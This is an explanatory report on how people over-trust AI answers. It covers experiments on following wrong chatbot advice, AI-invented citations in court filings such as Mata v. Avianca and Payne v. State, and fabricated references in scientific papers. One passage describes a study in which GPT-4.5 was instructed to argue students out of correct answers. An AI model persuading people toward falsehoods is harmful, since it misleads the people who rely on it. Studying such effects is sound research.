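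In the second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some people 30 seconds per puzzle. Without AI, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under the time limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice got 71.3% right when the chatbot was correct, which was better than people did without AI or a time limit. They got 12.1% right when the chatbot was wrong.

In the third experiment, some participants could earn 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The share of wrong advice that people rejected rose from 20.0% to 42.3%, while they followed correct advice slightly more often. This is the paper's best evidence that people can evaluate AI answers when they have reason to, although these participants still followed more than half of the wrong advice.

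People who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its mistakes. Those who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed thinking hard, were less affected.

### When does access to AI help?

These figures give a rough idea of how accurate an AI must be before access to it helps on average. If the AI is right with probability *p*, access changes a person's accuracy by

25*p* − 15(1 − *p*)

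percentage points. This is positive when *p* is above 15/40, or 37.5%. The same calculation with unrounded figures gives the first row below. The figures without AI in the other two rows come from a single puzzle per person, so their break-even points are less certain.

| Experiment | Right without AI | Right with a correct AI | Right with a wrong AI | Break-even accuracy of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
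| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third, with payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

Payment and feedback made people more accurate in every condition, but they also raised how often the AI had to be right for using it to help on average, because people who do well alone have less to gain from good advice and more to lose from bad advice. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave describes a good AI system as one that helps people when it is right and doesn't harm them when it is wrong. Among people who received payment and feedback, those with a wrong AI still did about 19 points worse than those with no AI, so the AI did not meet that standard.

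Current models are well above these thresholds on many kinds of questions. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% right even on the obscure questions in AA-Omniscience. Based on the first experiment's figures, people would get 67% of the puzzles right with an AI that is right 90% of the time, compared with 46% alone.

But this calculation gives every question equal weight, and an AI that is right about nine routine cases and wrong about the one emergency could still do harm. It also assumes that people would behave the same way with a better AI. They would probably follow it more often, which would increase both the gain and the loss. Someone who copies every answer is exactly as accurate as the AI, so they benefit whenever it is more accurate than they would be alone.

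A common objection is that the experimenters set the error rate unrealistically high, since few people would use a chatbot that was wrong half the time. The objection is fair about how often people are misled, but a lower error rate doesn't make people better at catching the errors that remain. In the first experiment, people consulted the chatbot on 53% of the puzzles where it was wrong and followed it in 80% of those cases. If it had been wrong on 5% of the puzzles instead of half, and people had behaved the same way, they would have adopted its mistakes on about 2% of all the puzzles.

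### More right answers, less awareness of the wrong ones

People can become more accurate on average while becoming less aware of their errors, as happened in the first experiment. People working alone were right 45.8% of the time but 65.3% confident, so they were overconfident by about 20 points. With a chatbot that was right half the time, people were right about 51% of the time and 77.0% confident. Accuracy rose by about 5 points and overconfidence by about 6.

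A better AI would reduce people's overconfidence. If accuracy rose to 67% and confidence stayed at 77%, people would be overconfident by only 10 points. But they still might not know which of their answers were wrong. In the third experiment, where people rated each answer separately, their confidence was almost the same whether the chatbot had been right or wrong. Still, the answers they felt surer of were somewhat more likely to be correct.

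Other experiments also show people performing better with AI while overestimating how well they did. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews a study by Fernandes and colleagues of 246 people, using logic problems from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Those with an AI scored about 3 points higher than expected without one, but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. Normally the weakest performers overestimate themselves the most, but with AI this difference between weak and strong performers shrank or disappeared, possibly because everyone was judging their ability by the same polished output.

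Koch also describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgement moved towards the confidence the AI expressed. The effect lasted after the AI was no longer involved.

### Do people learn to distrust a bad assistant?

People use the same chatbot for months, so they might learn from its mistakes. Jones and colleagues tested this by having students hold five short conversations with GPT-4.5, each about a question of physics, probability, logic or fact. GPT-4.5 had instructions to persuade them. In the first four conversations, it was right every time for some students and wrong every time for others. In the fifth, it argued against a correct answer that the student was sure of.

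Students who learned the correct answer after each conversation were less swayed by an AI that had been wrong. The AI that had always been right persuaded 67% of them to drop their correct answer, compared with 21% for the AI that had always been wrong. Without this feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not reduce the AI's influence. The figures were 38% and 48%, a difference small enough to be chance.

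An earlier experiment in the series, also without feedback, ended with questions that students were unsure about. On these questions, students accepted the always-wrong AI's answers 89% of the time and the always-right AI's answers 90% of the time. They rated the always-wrong AI as mistaken more often, so they seem to have noticed something, but this didn't change their behavior. Trust was high from the start and fell only when students saw evidence of errors.

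In the students' first conversation, on a question they had felt sure about, an AI that disagreed with them persuaded them 84% of the time when it was right and 57% of the time when it was wrong. People who know something about a subject can tell good arguments from bad ones to some extent. But the students could not do this on the questions they knew least about, which are the ones people usually take to a chatbot.

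In a further experiment with feedback, AI advisers persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65%, so the effect isn't just deference to anyone who offers advice. However, the AI advisers were instructed to win an argument, unlike typical assistants, and most participants were psychology students with little at stake.

### Is it rational to defer?

Someone who follows a chatbot that is usually right is behaving sensibly, even when the chatbot is wrong. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that deferring to a statistically better system may be the best choice.

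In five experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. People could always answer "I don't know". They chose these details because they rarely appear in text online, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got them wrong almost every time, so the accuracy of its advice couldn't explain why people followed it.

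In the first experiment, people chose "I don't know" 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. When the researchers displayed the AI's answer automatically, as search engines now do, the share of "I don't know" responses fell from 35% to 1%. In one experiment that also measured confidence, people without AI got 28% of the questions right and were 30% confident, which is very good calibration. With AI, they got 10% right and were 76% confident.

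Another version paid people ten cents for a right answer and took away ten cents for a wrong one, so answering was worthwhile only if they were more than 50% sure. With AI, their average confidence was 74%, so answering made sense to them, and they said "I don't know" only 2% of the time. Without AI, their average confidence was 38%, and they said "I don't know" 21% of the time, which was arguably not often enough.

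This suggests that people erred more in how much they believed the AI than in how they acted on that belief. Their belief was understandable, because nobody had told them that this model was very poor at film details, and most of their experience was probably with chatbots that are usually right. When Marcoccia and colleagues gave the same questions to stronger models, those models were often right on all but the hardest. The experiments therefore don't prove that deference is irrational, but they do show that a fluent answer can remove a well-founded doubt, and that people had no way to tell when their general trust in AI didn't apply.

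Payment helped somewhat. When the researchers reminded people of the stakes before every question, people consulted the AI less and got more answers right. "I don't know" responses also rose from 2% to 8%, compared with 41% without AI.

### Do explanations help?

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that whether explanations help people catch errors depends on the task. Explanations could help because a bad argument can be easier to spot than a bad answer.

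In one experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people solved visual pattern puzzles in stages. They got 37.0% right alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. When they then saw an explanation, their accuracy was 48.8%, but their confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale. The researchers found no sign that the explanation's effect depended on whether the AI was right, so it seems to have raised confidence just as much when the AI was wrong.

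In another study, 80 people answered LSAT questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which got 60% of the selected questions right. People who saw only its answers got 48.5% right. Those who also saw its explanations got 72.5% right, which was better than the AI itself. They corrected just under half of its errors (47.5%), compared with 27.5% for people who saw only the answers. The explanations probably helped because readers can check a verbal argument line by line against the question, which is harder to do with a description of a visual pattern.

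In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), high school graduates received problems from the Indian engineering entrance exam that most of them couldn't solve. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. The first column of figures below comes from the paper, and the second is calculated from it.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
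|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 75% | 58% |
| The model's written reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, one-sided explanations and written reasoning both made people accept more answers, but most of the extra acceptance went to answers that were right. These results are weaker than the paper's conclusion that both kinds of help persuade people whether or not the answer is correct. Only arguments on both sides clearly reduced acceptance of wrong answers while raising acceptance of right ones. Each group had 25 people, with eight problems per person, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

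In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were about equally confident in their decisions whether they saw one of two kinds of explanation or none. They were slightly more confident when the AI's advice was correct. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) report in *Quality Without Usefulness* that explanations raised confidence without improving accuracy, but their "readers" were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so the result isn't evidence about people.

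### People who trust too little

People in the same experiments also often ignored good advice. Cohen and colleagues told their puzzle solvers that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past, yet the solvers got only about 50% right after seeing its answers. On the LSAT questions, people who saw only the AI's answer agreed with just 62.5% of its correct ones, and they would have scored higher by copying it every time. Adding explanations raised that agreement to 89.2%. Fluent text can therefore correct people's tendency to give too little weight to a machine's bare answer.

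People may also differ in how readily they trust AI. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that trust in chatbots improved participants' accuracy when the chatbot was right and reduced it when the chatbot was wrong. Koch cites a study of 249 people by He and colleagues in which those who overestimated their own ability tended to reject AI advice they should have taken. A general warning to trust AI less would help some of these people and harm others, and all of them would still lack a way to tell which answers deserve trust.

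### Professionals at work

Nearly all of this evidence comes from students and paid volunteers answering questions that had no consequences for them. Professionals know more, can look things up and may have to answer for their mistakes, all of which should help them judge AI answers. But they are also busy, and the 30-second limit in Shaw and Nave's experiment made people less accurate whether the AI was right or wrong.

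Koch describes a survey by Lee and colleagues of 319 people who use AI in office and other knowledge work, covering 936 occasions on which they had used it. People who trusted the AI more reported putting less effort into critical thinking, while those more confident in their own ability reported putting in more. The survey relied on people's own accounts of their effort and can't show whether trust caused the difference or whether anyone's work became less accurate.

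The evidence on clinicians is even less direct. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study that linked doctors' regular use of AI during endoscopy to worse performance when they worked without it. That study concerns loss of skill, and the AI marked images instead of writing prose, so it doesn't measure how often doctors accept a fluent but mistaken summary of a patient's notes.

The students in Jones and colleagues' feedback experiments learned to distrust a bad assistant only when they saw the correct answer straight away. This gives some reason for concern about doctors. They have far more knowledge to test an answer against than the students did, but they may learn only weeks later whether a diagnosis was right, and sometimes they never find out.

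## Why do invented authorities keep reaching the courts?

Lawyers tend to find out about their mistakes sooner than doctors do, because other people can look up the authorities they cite, meaning statutes and earlier court decisions. Opposing lawyers have a motive to check, because exposing a false citation helps them win, and judges punish people who mislead the court. Readers of a scientific paper rarely have as much reason to check its references. Invented citations should therefore disappear from courts sooner than from most other places, yet more than three years after the first notorious example, judges still report about two new cases a day.

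### From one scandal to a database

That example was *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. Two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to look for precedents. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist, including one called *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the cases, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written and which contained more invented citations.

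In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He found that they had acted in bad faith, largely because of what they did after the citations were first questioned. Six weeks earlier, an Australian appeal court had found fictitious authorities in the submissions of a man representing himself, and suspected that he had used a program such as ChatGPT. His case got far less attention but was more typical of what followed.

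Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, started his database in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a real problem for the law. He includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. He also adds, at his discretion, some decisions in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. An entry can record only a warning, so the total is not a count of punishments.

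Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025, and about 90% of those decisions were from that year. Charlotin had 1,455 by mid-May 2026. Vaquill, a legal data vendor, found 2,184 on 10 October, and Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reported 2,334 on 23 November.

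The pace may now be slowing. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin credits most of the fall to better AI models and tools, which fits the drop in wrong answers on tests such as AA-Omniscience.

Part of the fall, however, may reflect delays in finding cases. If the quarters are based on decision dates, 1,390 of the cases were decided in 2026 and 944 earlier. The database held only 712 cases at the end of 2025, so Charlotin must have found about 230 of the older decisions later, and the counts for recent quarters will probably grow in the same way. The fourth quarter still looks low. At its present pace it would end with about 200 cases, and late discoveries would have to more than double that number to match the start of the year.

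### Who files them

Most of the people in the database have no lawyer. In October 2026, Vaquill counted 1,492 American entries, of which 885 concerned people representing themselves and 587 concerned lawyers. The number of lawyer entries has grown quickly, from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 American cases involving lawyers, up to October 2025. Half of the firms and offices responsible were solo practices, and another 40% had between 2 and 25 lawyers. She points to heavy caseloads and a lack of support staff, which is plausible because larger firms have more people to check a brief before filing. But she also notes that solo and small practices dominate the American profession, so part of the 90% must reflect how common they are.

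### What the count leaves out

A database of detected cases can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain false citations, because it includes neither the total number of AI-assisted filings nor the false citations that nobody noticed.

Stanford researchers have begun to measure how often lawsuits are drafted with AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses, but Proving It Is Another Matter* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the complaints (the documents that open lawsuits) they examined from Santa Clara County in 2026, up from almost none in 2022. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* gives a similar share for San Francisco. KQED's figures for both counties exclude debt-collection cases.

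These estimates depend heavily on method. Depending on its settings, one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints. Legal writing is full of stock phrases, which makes human and machine drafts hard to tell apart. To calibrate their detectors, the researchers compared new filings with two groups of known origin: filings from Charlotin's database, where hallucinations reveal AI use, and filings written before ChatGPT came out.

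If the figure of a third is roughly right, the 2,334 cases detected worldwide must be a small fraction of AI-assisted filings. Charlotin himself told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered". But the two figures can't be combined into an error rate, because complaints mostly set out facts and cite few authorities, while many of the invented cases turn up in later briefs.

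The errors courts miss are also likely to differ from the ones they catch. Among 50 decisions that Charlotin lists for 4 to 17 November 2025, 39 involved something wholly invented, usually a case. The other 11 involved only false quotations or misdescribed law. An opponent can discover an invented case by searching for its name, but has to read a real case to discover that it doesn't support the argument. Misdescribed cases are therefore probably more common than the database suggests, and better models may reduce them more slowly than they reduce invented ones.

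Other trackers have the same limits. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 British cases in October 2026 by counting suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

### Tools that search real cases

Legal publishers sell research tools that retrieve real decisions and write answers from them. These tools should rarely invent a case, but they can still misdescribe one, and the link to a real decision may make a lawyer less likely to read it.

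Pfefferkorn points to a study by several of her Stanford colleagues, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025), which tested specialist legal tools whose makers had advertised them as free of hallucinations or able to avoid them. Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of questions. Those versions are now old and the models behind such tools have improved greatly, so these rates are not a reliable guide to current products.

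Court orders show that the risk remains. In *Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI assistant. According to Vaquill, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit warned that errors remain possible "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". Among the 117 American lawyer entries that name a tool, about 57 name ChatGPT or a GPT model and 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. These figures don't show which kind of tool is safer, because nobody knows how many lawyers use each one, and about four entries in five don't identify the tool.

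### When a judge signs the error

False citations do more damage when they get into a court's own ruling. Hannah Payne is serving a life sentence in Georgia for murder. After the trial she asked for a new one, and an assistant district attorney, Deborah Leslie, opposed the request. Land (2026), in *Payne v. State*, writing for the Georgia Supreme Court, describes what happened next:

1. Leslie used AI software to draft the state's briefs and filed them without checking the citations.
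2. She used the software again to draft a proposed order for the judge. American judges often ask one side to do this.
3. On 12 September 2025 the judge refused a new trial, in an order that was largely Leslie's work. The Supreme Court later listed nine citations in it to cases that did not exist or did not support the point.
4. Payne appealed. In December Leslie filed a brief in the Supreme Court with nine more authorities that she would later have to withdraw.
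5. On 18 March 2026 the justices confronted her with the citations at a hearing. She replied that her draft of the order had been revised. They pointed out that the same cases were in her own earlier brief.
6. On 27 March she admitted that she had used AI and had not verified the results. She also identified twelve more bad citations in her filings to the trial court.
7. On 5 May the Supreme Court set the order aside. It suspended Leslie from appearing before it for six months and told the trial judge to issue a new order that neither side had drafted.

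The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports that at the hearing the Chief Justice also listed three quotations that don't exist. Leslie's proposed order was 37 pages long and the judge's was 33, according to Law&Crime, so somebody seems to have edited the draft without removing the false citations.

The citations had therefore gone uncorrected through an exchange of briefs with the defence and a judge's review. Putting them in a proposed order weakened the usual check, because the judge was reading them as a draft of his or her own reasoning. Once the judge signed the order, the invented law had a court's authority. Payne lost almost eight months and still had no valid ruling on her request. Two justices dissented in part, but only over the admonishment of the district attorney's office, which had apologized and disciplined Leslie.

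Judges' own staff have introduced errors too. Bloomberg Law reports that an intern for Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey used ChatGPT for legal research, which led to an order containing quotations that didn't exist. A clerk for Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi used the search chatbot Perplexity as a drafting assistant, and the resulting opinion referred to parties and allegations unrelated to the case. ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members led to error-riddled opinions* reports that both judges withdrew their rulings after litigants pointed out the errors. Wingate said the opinion was an early draft that had skipped his chambers' normal review.

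Wingate's case, a challenge to a state law restricting diversity programmes in schools and colleges, continued for another year. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal appeals court set aside his order blocking the law and gave the case to another judge. Charlotin records that Colombia's Supreme Court quashed a judge's order in November 2025 because it contained false quotations from case law.

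Someone harmed by such a ruling can appeal but will struggle to get compensation from the judge. Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order Is Covered by Judicial Immunity* (2026) reports a decision that a judge's immunity from lawsuits extends to an order allegedly written entirely by AI.

Prosecutors' errors are a newer concern. Pfefferkorn found no American prosecutors in the database up to October 2025. Payne's case is one example. In another, a California appeal court decided in August 2026 to appoint a judge to investigate AI errors in four Nevada County criminal cases (Johnson, 2026, *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases*).

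An opponent isn't always a reliable check either. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026) describes a judge who removed the lawyers on both sides after finding that both had used AI to argue. If each side has a chatbot answer the other's brief, perhaps no person will look up the cases until the judge does.

### Do punishments and new rules work?

Courts have responded to invented authorities mainly by punishing people after they file them. The examples below come from Charlotin, Vaquill, Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* and Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026).

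| Case | Who filed the material | What the court did |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca*, New York, 2023 | Lawyers | $5,000 fine and letters of explanation |
| *McNae v. ARAG*, Washington state, 2025 | People representing themselves | Struck out the filing and fined them $100 |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon, 2025–26 | Lawyer | Penalties and fees of about $110,000 |
| *Lnu v. Blanche*, federal appeals court, 2026 | Lawyers | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from that court |
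| Insurance dispute, Massachusetts | Lawyer | Removal from the case and up to $10,000 in the other side's costs |
| Disciplinary case, Ohio, 2026 | Lawyer | Indefinite suspension for four invented cases and other violations |

Most lawyers in the database faced lighter consequences than this. Vaquill found a financial penalty in 158 of the 587 American lawyer entries, with a median of $3,000, and a professional sanction in 116. Judges are often more lenient with lawyers who admit what they did. In *Couvrette*, the filing lawyer had deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law that rested on them, and the judge called this a coverup.

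The penalties have not obviously deterred lawyers. Entries involving American lawyers rose from about 17 a month in 2025 to about 39 a month in 2026, while the largest awards were also rising. But more lawyers were using AI over the same period. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, the law students who work at firms over the summer, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. The number of cases might have risen even faster without the penalties.

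Most lawyers who thought about the risk of filing an unchecked brief would probably check it, because suspension and public embarrassment are much worse than a $3,000 penalty. A penalty of that size wouldn't be much reason to check on its own. If checking takes $300 worth of time and an unchecked brief has a 1% chance of being penalized, the expected penalty is only $30.

Many lawyers don't seem to see a risk. In many of the cases Pfefferkorn studied, the lawyer hadn't understood that the tool could produce inaccurate results. Similarly, people in the experiments followed a chatbot's wrong answers without losing confidence. Heavier fines mainly deter lawyers who suspect that a citation may be false. Publicity about fines could help by making more lawyers suspicious. Even so, five lawyers in Pfefferkorn's sample appeared in more than one case, and one appeared in four within 30 days, although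 he may have filed some of those documents before the first judge reacted.

Certification rules are meant to raise that suspicion before a filing goes in. In October 2026, after the Payne case, another Georgia court began requiring people to disclose AI use in their filings, according to WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers when tools used in court* (2026). The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule for everyone but declined to adopt one, according to Vaquill. In *Lnu*, the Ninth Circuit required two years of certifications, but only from the firm it had punished.

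The argument against a general disclosure rule is that lawyers already have to check what they sign. Georgia's Supreme Court punished Leslie under an existing rule that makes parties responsible for the accuracy of their filings. A disclosure rule also burdens careful users of AI, and the judge still can't tell from a disclosure which citation is false. The rule is mainly useful as a reminder, but Pfefferkorn expects some lawyers to certify that they understand the danger and still file invented cases.

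Another idea is to ask for evidence along with the citation. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) describes a proposal by Shay Elbaum that anyone citing an unpublished decision should attach a copy. This would save opponents time, but the lawyers in *Mata* submitted copies that ChatGPT had invented. Charlotin notes that in an Indiana case from November 2025, a man representing himself got permission to file a "Case Law Verification Index", which contained further hallucinations. Such documents help only if someone compares them with an independent record.

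### Is the system working?

One reply is that the database records successes, because someone noticed each false citation and in most cases the judge didn't rely on it. Lawyers made mistakes, and courts dealt with bad citations, long before AI. Charlotin's view that the cases are few adds some weight to this reply, since he has good reason to talk up his subject.

The reply is strongest for invented cases in a contested lawsuit where both sides have competent lawyers. It is weaker for misdescribed cases, proposed orders, and disputes where the opponent has no lawyer or doesn't respond. *Payne* is a success only in that the last court to read the papers caught the error. Nobody knows how many similar orders never reached a higher court. A researcher could estimate this by checking every citation in a random sample of filings and orders, which would also give the error rate that the database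 can't.

Detection also takes time away from other cases. According to Bloomberg Government, Judge Marina Garcia Marmolejo, whose Texas court is among the busiest in the country, said she has "scant resources to spare" for hunting down false citations. She was punishing a lawyer whose brief cited only one real case, which the other side had supplied. In New York, Judge Lee Dunst had to research the law on AI misconduct when he should have been settling a routine procedural point. Detection also costs opponents money. An Illinois firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered their fake citations, but a person who exposes an invented case may recover nothing if whoever filed it has no money.

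Despite these harms, AI also helps people who can't afford a lawyer. Charlotin told Bloomberg Government that AI has improved access to justice, even though many of the invented citations come from such people, and that the errors are a reasonable tradeoff. This is an informed opinion, but it isn't a measurement of whether they win more often or get fairer outcomes. The puzzle experiments give it some indirect support, since people who did poorly alone had the most to gain from good advice, and people who go to court without legal training are often in that position.

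People without lawyers also bear the consequences of AI's mistakes. In 2023 a court in Maine dismissed the complaint of a person who had no lawyer and had cited two fabricated cases, and it awarded costs to the other side. Pfefferkorn calls it a scandal that AI tools have let down so many people who represent themselves.

Banning AI for people without lawyers would remove its benefits along with its errors, and courts could hardly enforce a ban when detectors disagree so widely. Fines would also work poorly, since these litigants have little money and no licence to lose. They need an easy way to check whether a case exists and what the court decided. Even the lawyers in *Mata* said they had turned to ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them only limited access to federal cases.

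## How far have fabricated references entered science?

An opposing lawyer may look up the citations in a court filing, but scientific papers go to peer reviewers, who are usually unpaid and short of time, and few of them check the reference list line by line. Public catalogues list most published papers, so researchers can search them for millions of cited titles and estimate what share don't exist, whereas Charlotin's database doesn't allow a similar estimate for court filings.

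### Titles that match nothing

The broadest estimate comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, who checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers dating from January 2020 to August 2025. Three of their four archives (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) hold preprints, which are papers that authors post without waiting for peer review. The fourth, PubMed Central, holds published articles in medicine and biology, and they used a 10% sample of it. The checking went as follows:

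1. Software read the title of each cited work and searched for it in two large catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, allowing for small differences in spelling. It found 95.1% of them.
2. A language model, GPT-4o mini, removed entries that were probably not academic works. That left 2.33% unmatched.
3. The software read the remaining titles again, in case it had misread them, and repeated the search. That left 1.54%.
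4. The researchers looked for the rest in Google Scholar. They accepted a title if they found a clear record of it, or if several papers had cited a work of that name.

A title that still matches nothing may be real, for example if no catalogue covers its journal. Zhao and colleagues therefore don't label any single reference as false. The share of unmatched titles was steady until ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and they treat that earlier share as the normal level of error. They count only the rise above it as hallucinated. If the unmatched share in an archive rose from a steady 0.5% to 0.8%, they would estimate that 0.3% of its titles were hallucinated.

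| Archive | What it holds | Estimated share of references hallucinated, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints in physics, mathematics and computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Preprints in social science, law and the humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Published medical and biological articles | 0.27% | 8,140 |

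If trends continued to the end of the year, the four archives gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025. Zhao and colleagues call this estimate conservative because their method allows for misspellings and checks only titles. The Google Scholar step also lowers the count, since an invented title can pass it once several papers have copied that title.

Most of the affected papers contain only a few such references. On arXiv, the share of papers with a small proportion of unmatched titles (up to 10%) rose by 3.6 percentage points over the period, while the share with half or more rose by 0.1. Journal prestige only weakly predicts how common these references are. In PubMed Central, the least influential tenth of journals had the highest rates and the most influential tenth had the lowest, but rates for the journals in between varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend.

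Existing checks stop only a minority of fabricated references. Moderators at arXiv screen submissions for basic quality but don't audit reference lists. The manuscripts they rejected had a much higher rate of hallucinated references, 2.2% by August 2025, but an estimated 78.8% of all non-existent references still got through. Zhao and colleagues also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints containing references with unmatched titles to their published versions in journals. They estimate that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained, so authors, reviewers and editors together had removed about one in seven.

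### Who cites them, and who gets the credit

Zhao and colleagues compared papers containing unmatched titles with papers from the same field and month, looking at the last-named author, who in many fields is the senior one. Up to 2022, last authors on the affected papers had published about 62% fewer papers than their counterparts on arXiv and bioRxiv, 73% fewer on SSRN and 27% fewer in PubMed Central. By 2025 they were publishing about as much as their counterparts. Small teams and people writing alone also had higher rates of unmatched titles. Newcomers know less of the literature, so they are less likely to find an invented title odd, and AI probably helps them write more papers.

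The author names in hallucinated references are often invented too, and match a real researcher's profile 22.2% less often than names in ordinary references do. When they do match, the credit tends to go to already prominent researchers, who had published 68.8% more papers and been cited 58.3% more often than those named in comparable real references. Men's names were also slightly more common.

The real references in the affected papers lean towards prominent researchers too. Zhao and colleagues suspect that AI tools also picked many of these references. That is plausible, but newcomers to a field may cite its best-known researchers without using AI.

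Researchers usually learn of a false citation by accident. Naddaf and Quill's *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* describes how Google Scholar alerted Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse, that a dental journal had cited him. He didn't recognize the cited work, whose title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) reports that Sarah Richardson learned of a false citation from the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly*, who had decided to write to the people concerned.

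In other cases, the paper exists but its author is invented. Language models tend to give imaginary experts the same few names, such as Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* (Maiberg, 2026) describes a study in which researchers at Samsung and the University of Warsaw searched for these names on Zenodo, an open repository run by the physics laboratory CERN. They found 1,655 records with such authors, attributed to journals that don't exist, and many had false dates. Zenodo gives every upload a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers attach to papers, so a reference to one of these records would pass any check that only looks up the DOI.

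### An audit of medical papers

Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, became interested in the problem after nearly publishing a false reference himself. In an interview in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026), he said he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and had checked every reference because he knew about hallucination. The journal's editor still found one that didn't exist.

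Topaz and four colleagues then audited 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central's open-access collection, published between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. They checked only the 97.1 million references that had an identifier, such as a PubMed number, and published their results in *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026), the team flagged a reference as suspicious if its identifier led to a different paper from the one it described. They then searched for the cited title in four databases. If they found the work in any of them, they recorded an ordinary reference error, and if they found it in none, they recorded a fabrication.

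Investigators found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. As in the broader study, most of the affected papers (91%) had only one or two.

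According to a press release from the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the team works, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of these papers when the team checked. Delay explains part of that figure, because some of the papers were only weeks old and journals are slow to make corrections. But it also includes papers that had been in print for two or three years.

Topaz puts the system's accuracy at 91%. The team validated it on 500 records and estimated how often a flagged reference was truly fabricated, but not how many fabricated references it missed. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, called the findings serious but complained that the letter gives few details of the method.

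### Why one total is so much larger

Zhao and colleagues' estimate of fabricated references for 2025 is 36 times what Topaz's team found in just over three years. Zhao and colleagues covered more archives, but that explains only a small part of the difference. For PubMed Central alone, they estimate 8,140 fabricated references in August 2025, about twice Topaz's total for the whole period.

In the last quarter of 2025, Topaz's team found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. That many papers would have had about 390,000 references with identifiers, so roughly one in 7,700 was fabricated. Zhao and colleagues' rate of 0.27%, or one in 370, is about twenty times as high.

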